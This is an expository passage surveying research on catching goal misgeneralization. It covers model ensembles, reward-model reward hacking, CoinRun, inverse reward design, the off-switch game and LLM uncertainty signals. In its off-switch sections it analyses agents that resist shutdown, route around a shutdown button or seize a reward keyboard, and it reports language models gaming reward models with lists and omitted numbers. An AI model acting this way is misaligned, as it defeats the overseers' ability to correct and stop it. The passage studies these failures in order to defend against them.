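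Correlated errors reduce the number of opinions that an ensemble really contains. If $J$ members have errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models acting as judges, which makes them worth about 2.18. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item would have defeated all nine.

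On the other 659 items, at least one judge was right and at least one was wrong, so a rule that stops whenever the judges disagree would stop about two thirds of the time. If the judges were unanimous on the 51 failures, 15% of the unanimous verdicts, which the rule would let through, were wrong.

Disagreement between models is more useful for flagging a possible error than for finding the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine tenths of those the majority got wrong. A majority vote overrules the dissenting models in these cases, but a person alerted to the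 disagreement could have investigated it.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no rule for choosing among the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. A trigger that calls in a person when the models disagree can still help in those cases, but only if the models are wrong in different ways.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores how good an answer is, having learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model serves as a learned goal, so an error in it can give the language model a wrong goal. Researchers call it reward hacking when the language model finds answers that score well without being good.

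Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined whether several reward models could catch each other's errors. For each task and network size, they trained 25 reward models, starting from five networks pretrained separately on general text and training each five separate times on people's choices. The 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The disagreements grew as a language model learned to satisfy one of the reward models.

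An ensemble of five helped. The researchers used it to choose the best of several summaries, then counted how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model.

| Reward models that choose the summary | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 90% |

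The extra variety from separate pretraining helped, but it did not stop reward hacking. About 8% of the answers in the data from human raters were lists, but after training with the ensemble, roughly half of the language model's answers were. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries. Rewarding factual accuracy made them short and led the model to leave out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes highly, so a penalty for disagreement could not discourage them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model's answers far from the reward models' training data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same mistaken way.

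Researchers later looked for ensembles that needed less compute or were more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several designs, including one large network with many small output layers, averages of several models' weights, and mixtures of specialised sub-networks. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses the disagreement when training the language model, so that the model becomes more cautious about answers with uncertain scores.

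A simple proof shows why none of this can remove a shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that judge $j$ gives answer $a$ as the answer's true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$. For any function $h$,

$$q(a) + e_j(a) = \big[q(a)+h(a)\big] + \big[e_j(a)-h(a)\big]$$

Let $h$ be a bonus for lists. The left side describes judges who may all be biased towards lists, and the right side describes a world in which lists really are better by that amount. The scores and any measure of their disagreement are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the scores can show which is true. Deciding between them requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or a person who reads it.

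Afrin and Shihab's experiments also found that the benefit of ensembles was modest. In one, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, on mathematical word problems, using all five judges instead of one increased the rate of choosing a correct answer by 2.8 percentage points, and no more sophisticated way of combining the scores reliably beat a plain average.

### Making models disagree on purpose

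If separate training runs all find the simplest rule, designers can train for disagreement directly. Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can get every one right by looking at the animal or by looking at the background. To find both rules, their method (DivDis) needs a set of unlabelled pictures from the new setting, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass. It then trains one network with two output layers, called heads, to minimize

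$$\underbrace{\sum_i L(f_i)}_{\text{errors in training}} + \;\lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i;f_j)}_{\text{dependence on new pictures}} + \;\lambda_2 \underbrace{\sum_i R(f_i)}_{\text{lopsided answers}}$$

The first term makes each head fit the labelled data. In the second term, $I$ is the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. The last term stops a head from, for example, calling every new picture a cow. The method makes the heads independent rather than rewarding opposite answers, because a head that always contradicts the other could be using the same feature.

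Someone must then choose between the heads. DivDis selects the new pictures on which the heads differ most, and a person labels them. One label can be enough. For example, labelling a picture of a cow in the desert shows which head recognises animals. Alternatively, a person can inspect which part of a training picture each head responds to. DivDis scored 82.4% on the bird pictures where the ordinary ensemble scored 34.8%.

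Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train their models one after another, in a method called D-BAT. The first model trains normally. The second must also fit the training data, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. With two classes, and with $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the probabilities that the two models give to the same class, the penalty is

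$$A = -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

If both models give a probability of 0.97, the penalty is about 2.8. If one gives 0.97 and the other 0.03, the penalty is 0.06. The researchers prove for a simplified case that when colour and shape predict the label equally well and the first model uses colour, the second will use shape. The proof requires unlabelled examples that combine colours and shapes in new ways.

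In one experiment, each digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. An ordinary network got 12.3% right, where guessing would get about 10%, and the better of two D-BAT models got 90.2%. Another experiment measured confidence, which is closer to a signal that could trigger caution. On pictures of unfamiliar objects, ordinary ensembles often gave one class a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. On familiar pictures, D-BAT ensembles were almost as accurate as ordinary ones (91.2% against 92%).

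### The unlabelled data decide the result

Both methods need examples of the new setting before the agent acts in it. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy depends heavily on the mix of examples. They varied the share of unlabelled pictures on which the misleading rule and the correct one give the same answer. D-BAT worked best when that share was zero and DivDis when it was one half, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from the best mix. As the share approaches one, almost no pictures distinguish the two rules, so neither method can separate them. Designers cannot easily measure the share, because that requires knowing the correct answers.

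The type of network also matters. The second-best network scored up to 20 points lower than the best, and training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues also prove that variety alone is not enough. For a set of $n$ new examples, there can be $2n-1$ models that all do no better than guessing, even though any two of them agree on at most half of the examples.

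The second model doesn't have to be right for its disagreement to trigger a request for help. Even if it is wrong in its own way, it can still contradict the first model near a misplaced coin. But it may also contradict the first model in many other places. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that when old and new data are easy to tell apart, the second model may learn only to distinguish them and never find another useful feature. It could then agree with the first model on anything familiar and disagree on anything new, in which case the ensemble would do little more than detect novelty.

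### One question about the coin

In *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues applied this approach to the CoinRun game using their own algorithm, ACE. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right end. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right and storing the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared images from these steps with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.

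One agent pursued the average of the two candidates. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one candidate scored highly, and chose the right candidate. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels with the chosen candidate as its reward. All tests used random coin positions, and the trained agents played 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
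|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE agent serving both candidate goals | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, which is true of the margin over the baseline, but the agent still missed the coin on 28% of levels. In at least one case, it turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

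A person answered one question about the goal before the tests, and the answer applied to every later level. This took far less of a person's time than the method of Trinh and colleagues, whose agent asked a mentor about individual moves.

The evidence is thin, however. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot see how it produced the two candidates, and the people who tested it work for or with the company that makes it. They report results for only one game and no control agent that had the same extra training on the new levels without ACE, although that training lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. The most important question is how often ACE would include the intended goal among its candidates when nobody knows in advance what that goal looks like.

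### Which conflicts concern the goal

Disagreement between models gives an earlier warning than the action probabilities of a single policy, which changed mostly at the far wall. A policy that pursues the coin jumps when it reaches the coin, so the models disagree while there is still time to ask the mentor. This requires at least one model to have learned a goal that calls for a different move there. That goal need not be the intended one, because the mentor supplies the right move.

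Different random seeds provide such a member when the goals are equally easy to learn and training chooses between them arbitrarily, as with the two colour grids. When one goal is easier, designers have to force the models to disagree, which requires examples where the goals lead to different behaviour. Neither approach works if the wrong goal earns more reward in training than the intended one, as with the claw that only appeared to grasp the ball. A policy that really tried to grasp the ball would score worse, so a search for models that fit the training data would reject the only model whose disagreement would be useful.

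Even a real conflict between two policies may not reflect a difference in their goals. One might jump over a saw now and the other a step later, both on their way to the coin. Comparing reward functions instead of actions avoids this kind of false alarm. Two reward functions that favour the coin will give similar scores to an image of the character touching it, whichever route each policy would have taken, while one that favours the wall will score the image differently.

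## Acting cautiously over several explicit hypotheses about the goal

Designers can also program an agent to compare possible goals explicitly. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability and uses the list whenever it chooses an action. A hypothesis may be a reward function, or a world-model that predicts both what will happen and what will bring reward. The program stores uncertainty about the goal separately, so it doesn't have to show up in a trained network's action probabilities.

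Bayes' rule turns the probability of a hypothesis before any data (its prior) into its probability afterwards (its posterior). Every CoinRun training level fits "coin" and "right end" equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, and priors of 0.3 for "coin" and 0.7 for "right end" stay the same after any number of levels. Training therefore can't remove the intended goal from the agent's list of hypotheses, as ordinary training can remove it from a network. But training can't correct a bad prior either. If the designers give "coin" a prior of 1 in 10,000, the agent will still give it that probability when it comes to its first misplaced coin.

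Doubt about the goal doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. Suppose the coin is behind the character, the right-hand end is ahead, and there is time to reach only one.

| Choice | Reward if the coin counts | Reward if the right end counts | Expected reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coin | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Run right | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ask someone who knows | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

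An agent that maximizes expected reward and can't ask will run right, as it would if it had no doubt. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Inverse Reward Design* that planning with a probability distribution over rewards leads to the same behaviour as planning with their average. Doubt changes what the agent does only if it can learn more, for example by asking, or if its decision rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

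### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers write a reward with certain training situations in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there, so it is evidence of what they want in those situations and perhaps in no others.

The agent first works out how it would behave in training under the written reward. It summarizes that behaviour as a list of counts $\tilde\phi$, such as the number of steps on grass. A candidate for the true reward, with weights $w$, then fits the evidence better if this behaviour would score well under it:

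$$P(\text{written reward}\mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\big(k\,w^{\mathsf T}\tilde\phi\big)$$

The constant $k$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. (Computing the posterior exactly would require comparing every reward the designer might have written, so the researchers approximate it.)

The test environment for the method was "Lavaland", a grid where a robot must reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass. The designer forgets that lava exists, and lava never appears in training, so a reward that heavily penalizes lava fits the evidence exactly as well as one that ignores it.

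The robot draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and picks the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Suppose a shortcut over one lava square saves 6 points, and the sampled rewards for lava range from −10 to 10. If lava is worth −10, the shortcut scores 4 points less than the detour, so the robot takes the detour. In the simple version of the experiment, where the robot could identify each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided lava. A robot that took the written reward literally had no reason to avoid it and could drive straight through.

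Another of their tests resembles CoinRun more closely. In training, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain, much as the coin and the wall always appeared together. In the test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that registered as the target on both.

The researchers also removed the robot's ability to identify terrain, so that each square was just a list of 50 numbers. The method still worked well when the written reward depended directly on those numbers. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The training behaviour then depended on the labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers. This made it harder to infer which rewards would explain the behaviour and how uncertain to be about them. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous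 Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies a similar idea to a robot that learns from demonstrations. That robot avoids water because the demonstrations contained none.

In CoinRun the written reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. Inverse reward design would still make the agent doubt it, because the method treats rewards that lead to the same training behaviour as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. This would protect against rewards that are wrong in ways nobody noticed, but the agent would lose the correct information that a moved coin still earns the points.

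Worst-case planning also needs a reference behaviour that scores zero under every candidate reward. If that behaviour is doing nothing, a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is. If it is the average behaviour in training, the agent tries to do what it did in training, which in CoinRun could mean running right. The second choice did best in Lavaland, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They also acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions to fix this.

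### The incentive to defer

An agent that is uncertain about what people want may have a reason to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The action has utility $U$ for the person, the robot's only aim is to maximize that utility, and it doesn't know $U$. If the person allows the action exactly when $U$ is not negative, the robot's gain from waiting is

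$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)\;\ge\;0$$

The gain is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to its being negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant considers booking a hotel for Alice. If her utility is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant in the second case is more confident that Alice wants the booking, and it still asks, but it gains only 0.5 by asking.

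Even a small chance of mishearing Alice's answer can eliminate such a small gain. Suppose the assistant mishears her with probability $e$. With the wider doubt, asking is worth $18(1-e)-8e$, which beats booking as long as $e$ is below about 31%. The confident assistant should stop asking once $e$ exceeds about 1.2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics for any beliefs about the person's utility and errors.

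An agent that is confident of a wrong goal therefore has only a weak incentive to ask. If the agent in the coin example were 99% sure that the right end counted, running right would be worth 9.9 points and asking 10, so any penalty for asking above 0.1 points would stop it from asking. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the off-switch game, the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

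Neth also points out that the argument assumes the agent maximizes expected utility, because such an agent never expects free information to be harmful. Agents that give special weight to bad outcomes can sometimes prefer not to learn. The worst-case planner in Lavaland is such an agent, so the off-switch theorem doesn't guarantee that it would defer.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

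The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the best-known objection, "fully updated deference", in reply to Russell's group at Berkeley. An agent that defers in order to learn will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off even before then, so that it can finish learning and act on the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both which sources of information the agent has and how well calibrated it is.

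Defenders reply that if the agent really has learned what people want, its refusal to stop does them little harm by their own standards. Refusal is dangerous when the agent has settled on a false goal, and if it updates soundly, that happens because its prior gave the true goal zero probability. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is. The reply is right that the fault lies in the prior, but people want an off switch precisely for cases where something like the prior is wrong.

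A second reply is that the agent may never finish learning. Ordinary CoinRun levels can't show whether the coin matters, so an agent that has seen them all is still uncertain. But doubt that nothing can resolve doesn't change what an expected-reward maximizer does. It still runs right, for an expected 7 points rather than 3. Doubt gives it a reason to defer only while it expects someone's answer to be informative.

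*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an agent can be uncertain and still ignore every instruction. In its example game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The person knows $\theta$, while the agent gives each value a probability of one half. One system in ten has a sign error and computes $2+52\theta$ instead. The faulty system is as uncertain about $\theta$ as the others, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so no recommendation from the person can change its choice. In 5% of all games, a faulty system takes the risky action when it is really worth −50. Averaged over all games, this is a loss of 2.5 points per game, which is more than the 2 points anyone can win in a single game.

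Carey then forces the system to obey a shutdown command regardless of its calculations, which lets the person secure an average of 0.9 points. But if the faulty system can find a route that avoids the button, it takes that route and the losses return.

Even without such errors, the conditions for safe deference can be strict. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an agent uncertain about preferences will shut down when it should. One is that the agent knows what the person has observed. A CoinRun agent would not meet this condition if its description of the screen left out the coin. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that don't depend on doubt about the goal. For example, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks separate safety objectives above the task, so the agent considers the task only after satisfying them.

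### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with a separate rule for asking. Their idealized agent has a prior over a possibly infinite list of world-models, each of which includes a prediction of rewards between 0 and 1. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a number $\beta$, such as 0.95.
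2. It finds the plan with the best worst case, meaning the highest minimum expected reward across those models.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, it lets the mentor act.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one yields more reward, the agent comes to favour that action.

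Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event $E$ and imagine a world-model $\mu_E$ that matches the true world until $E$ occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, the two models make identical predictions, so the data can't change the ratio of their probabilities. This is the same likelihood ratio of 1 as in CoinRun, but here it works in the designers' favour by keeping a warning alive. As long as $\mu_E$ is among the models that the agent considers, causing $E$ has a worst case of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of the warning, then

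$$P(\text{the agent is ever the first to cause } E)\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

With a prior of 0.001 for the warning, keeping this risk below 5% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99995. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or know that it is bad, but the agent's list must contain models complex enough to detect it.

In CoinRun training, no character runs past a coin or takes one far from the wall, so both actions are unprecedented when the coin is in the middle of a level. A sufficiently pessimistic agent finds no plan with a worst case above zero and asks the mentor, who takes the coin. Taking a coin there now has a precedent, and the reward that follows refutes the hypothesis that doing so is bad.

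Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to a more serious ambiguity about reward. Suppose a person types in the agent's rewards. One world-model predicts whatever number the keyboard registers, and another predicts how satisfied the person is. Their predictions match until somebody tampers with the keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right, while a pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from doing so. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument that needs more rigour.

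### An upper limit on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) put the caution in a separate guardrail, a program that rejects an agent's proposed action when the risk of harm is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote can overrule that member, but the highest estimate of the risk on the committee is never lower than that member's.

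To keep far-fetched theories from dominating, the guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior probability of the true theory and $\delta$ an acceptable chance of failure. If

$$\alpha<\delta\,P(i^*)$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory stays in the set at every step. The highest harm estimate in the set is then an upper limit on the true probability of harm. The factor $\delta$ allows for misleading data. A true theory that starts at 0.01, for instance, has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.0005.

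The researchers tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of features it shared with a hidden pattern. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, which counted as harm. Each game lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games per setting. With 1,024 equally probable patterns, the guarantee at $\delta=0.05$ holds only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005.

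With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the harm estimates of all the theories, so the experiment doesn't show a practical advantage over averaging. But rewards gave steady evidence about the hidden pattern, so the average could improve during the game. Where the data can't distinguish the theories, as in CoinRun, the average would stay wrong.

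### A right goal with one chance in a hundred

Suppose the posterior gives "right end" a probability of 0.99 and "coin" a probability of 0.01. The coin is behind the character, and there is time to reach only one of the two. Success is worth 1 and failure 0.

With $\beta=0.95$, Cohen and Hutter's agent considers only the hypothesis "right end", because its probability already exceeds 0.95. Running right then has a worst case of 1. No mentor can seem better than that, so the agent leaves the coin behind without asking. With $\beta=0.995$, the agent must also consider "coin". Each direction then has a worst case of 0, so the agent asks the mentor.

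Suppose that leaving the coin causes harm with probability 0.9 if the coin counts and never otherwise. The average estimate of harm is $0.01\times0.9=0.009$, so a guardrail that used the average and rejected actions above 5% would let the agent leave the coin. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail instead uses the highest estimate in its set of hypotheses. At this point, any $\alpha$ up to 0.01 keeps "coin" in the set, so the guardrail's estimate is 0.9 and it rejects the action. The guarantee over time requires a smaller $\alpha$, below 0.0005 when $\delta=0.05$ and the prior is 0.01.

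Both methods can therefore stop an agent that is 99% sure of the wrong goal, which no threshold on its top action probability can do reliably. But designers must choose $\beta$ and $\alpha$ without knowing how improbable the right goal is. If "coin" had started with a probability of 0.001, the agent with $\beta=0.995$ would have ignored it too.

### The price in excess caution

If improbable theories can block an action, silly ones can too. With $\alpha=0.0005$, the guardrail's set can hold as many as 2,000 equally probable theories, any one of which can block an action. If each independently blocked a random 0.1% of actions, only about 14% of actions would be allowed ($0.999^{2000}\approx0.135$). Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

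The mentor's help can have a lasting effect, because an answer about the coin also applies to later levels. Cohen and Hutter's result that requests for help die out is consistent with this, but it holds only in the limit and doesn't specify how many steps the agent needs to become useful.

This kind of caution can be far more selective than novelty detection. An agent that considers only "coin" and "right end" as possible goals won't ask for help when it sees a new background, because neither hypothesis gives backgrounds any value. But the agent is selective because its list of goals is short, and a short list is more likely to omit the right one.

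### What the guarantees take for granted

Both theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero. Suppose a CoinRun agent considers only "go right", "reach the wall" and "finish the level quickly". Running past the coin is acceptable under all three, so even a $\beta$ of 0.999999 changes nothing. Inverse reward design depends on the same assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if Lavaland described terrain by its colour values, their simple reward functions probably couldn't express the true reward. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee needs a similar assumption about the mentor's policy.

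Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a computer program could express, so the truth is very likely among them. But nobody can compute the posterior over these models, and each model's prior probability may be tiny. A tiny prior requires a more extreme $\beta$ or $\alpha$, which admits more silly theories.

Approximate calculation can miss the right goal even when it is on the list of hypotheses. If a program represents the posterior by five random samples, a goal with probability 0.01 has a 5% chance of being among them, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 samples. An ensemble is a similarly rough approximation, and it does worse if every member has learned the simplest goal. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent might learn to exploit errors in a learned risk estimator.

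The theorems also cover only an agent whose program follows the cautious rule. Suppose designers train a network to imitate such an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels. The two goals never conflict there, so the agent never asks which is right, and the network has no example of that question to copy. If the agent sometimes asked for help for another reason, such as an unfamiliar ledge, the network might learn to ask at ledges rather than when the goals conflict, so the caution itself can misgeneralize.

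A different problem arises when an agent knows what people want but is indifferent to it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states three premises behind the argument for deference: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Making an agent more uncertain addresses the second premise, but an agent that has learned a proxy goal violates the first.

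Suppose an agent values only reaching the right end and knows that people want the coin. It expects that a person would stop it beside the coin half the time. Waiting for permission is therefore worth half as much to it as running on, so it runs on. The person's decision gives the agent no information about anything it values, and a robot in the off-switch game has no reason to wait for such a decision. The agent's beliefs about people's wishes may be accurate and well calibrated, but no threshold on its uncertainty about those wishes would stop it, because it has no doubt that people want the coin.

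### Towards a working guardrail

LawZero, an AI safety organization in Montreal, is trying to build a practical predictor along these lines. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for it and proposes training the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, using statements labelled with their context. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* gives the example of separating "Newton has an apple" from a record that Newton said so. This distinction addresses the kind of ambiguity in which a system might learn either what is true or what a person would say.

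Scientist AI combines an estimator of probabilities with a generator of hypotheses about the world. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, training an assistant to please people can give it goals that nobody intended, so the estimator's training never involves acting in the world. The estimator would serve as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking actions that it estimates may cause harm. An agent's indifference to human wishes would then matter less, because the caution would not depend on the agent's motives.

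LawZero says the safety argument rests on assumptions and covers one specific risk, that the predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. Even with a perfectly honest predictor, a guardrail that used only the overall probability of harm could let a harmful action through. If "coin" has a probability of 0.01, the overall probability of harm is 0.009, as before. To catch the harmful action in the misplaced-coin example, the guardrail would need a very low threshold or a search for the improbable theory that predicts harm. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed an efficient search of that kind as an unsolved problem.

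## What a language model's uncertainty reveals about its goals

Researchers have to measure a language model's uncertainty indirectly, such as by how much its answers vary, because the model does not keep a list of possible goals with a probability for each. Most of these measurements concern the model's answer, and a model can be certain of its answer even when it has misread what the user wants.

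Suppose a user asks a language model how many people live in Georgia, meaning the country, which has about 3.7 million. The model interprets "Georgia" as the US state, which has about 11 million, and gives that figure. A model in this situation could be uncertain about its answer (is it 11 million or 12?), the task (does the question contain enough information?) or what the user wants (the state or the country?).

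### Five signals

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position $t$ it gives every possible token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens written so far. The model computes these probabilities anyway, but they mix doubt about the answer with doubt about its wording. If the model is equally likely to write "11 million", "about eleven million" or "roughly 11 million people", the entropy is 1.58 bits, although all three give the same answer.

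Measuring variation in meaning avoids this problem. A program draws several answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. One common test, described in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The three answers about Georgia then form one group, so the entropy is zero.

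A third signal is stated confidence, which is the model's answer when asked how likely it is to be right. Any model can be asked this, but it produces the number the same way it produces other text, so the number is reliable only if the model has learned to match such numbers to its actual chances of being right.

The fourth comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it works. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a probe trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. It served as a trigger signal, flagging a question as unanswerable if the probe's output crossed a threshold while the model was still reasoning.

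Finally, an agent may ask the user a clarifying question.

| Signal | What it mainly measures | Result for the Georgia question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Doubt about the answer and its wording | Doubt about wording only |
| Variation in meaning | Doubt about the answer | No doubt |
| Stated confidence | Doubt about whatever the prompt mentions, usually the answer | High confidence |
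| Probe of activations | Whatever the training labels distinguish, such as whether a task has an answer | Depends on the labels |
| Clarifying question | Doubt about the task or the user's wishes, if the model has learned to ask about it | No question |

Liang and colleagues rank a model's internal signals by how much information they carry. The model computes token probabilities from its activations, and the meanings of its answers depend on the tokens, so each stage can lose information but not add any. In one of their examples, the sampled answers to a math question agreed on a wrong result, but the activations were close to a pattern associated with uncertainty, so a probe could have caught an error that sampling would have missed. That example used a very small model, with half a billion parameters, and doesn't show how often this happens. If the activations contain no trace of a second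 reading of the question, no later signal will reveal one.

### A right answer to the wrong question

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. Suppose the assistant is well calibrated on population figures and gives the Georgia figure with 95% confidence. It would pass a calibration test that always specified "the US state" or "the country". Now suppose 1,000 users ask population questions about Georgia without specifying which they mean, and 300 of them mean the country. The assistant answers all of them for the state and gets 95% of those figures right. Only 665 users receive the figure they wanted, even though the assistant stated 95% confidence each time.

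If every training question about Georgia's population had been about the state, "give the state's population" and "give the population of the place the user means" would have earned the same reward. CoinRun had the same ambiguity, but its agent had no way of learning about the other goal, whereas a language model has probably read about both Georgias and could name them if asked. The signals of uncertainty about its answer don't measure that knowledge.

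*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes prompting an agent for two separate estimates, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. In the tests, half of the tasks had incomplete instructions. For example, the researchers removed words such as "black" or "leather" from product descriptions in an online shop, and told an agent in a simulated household to put a mug "somewhere". Across several benchmarks and models, agents prompted for separate estimates made better decisions about when to ask for clarification than agents using existing methods. An agent can spot this kind of gap by reading the instruction closely, but it would have more trouble noticing that it had misunderstood a request that sounds complete and that it has always interpreted in the same wrong way.

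Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, reviewed 120 papers and matched five sources of uncertainty to suitable responses:

- an instruction with several valid readings: ask the user;
- a missing or outdated fact: look it up or defer to someone else;
- an unreliable tool: repeat the query or check another source;
- an early error that affects later steps: go back or make a new plan;
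- several agents that agree because they share an error: weigh their claims or keep the dissenting views.

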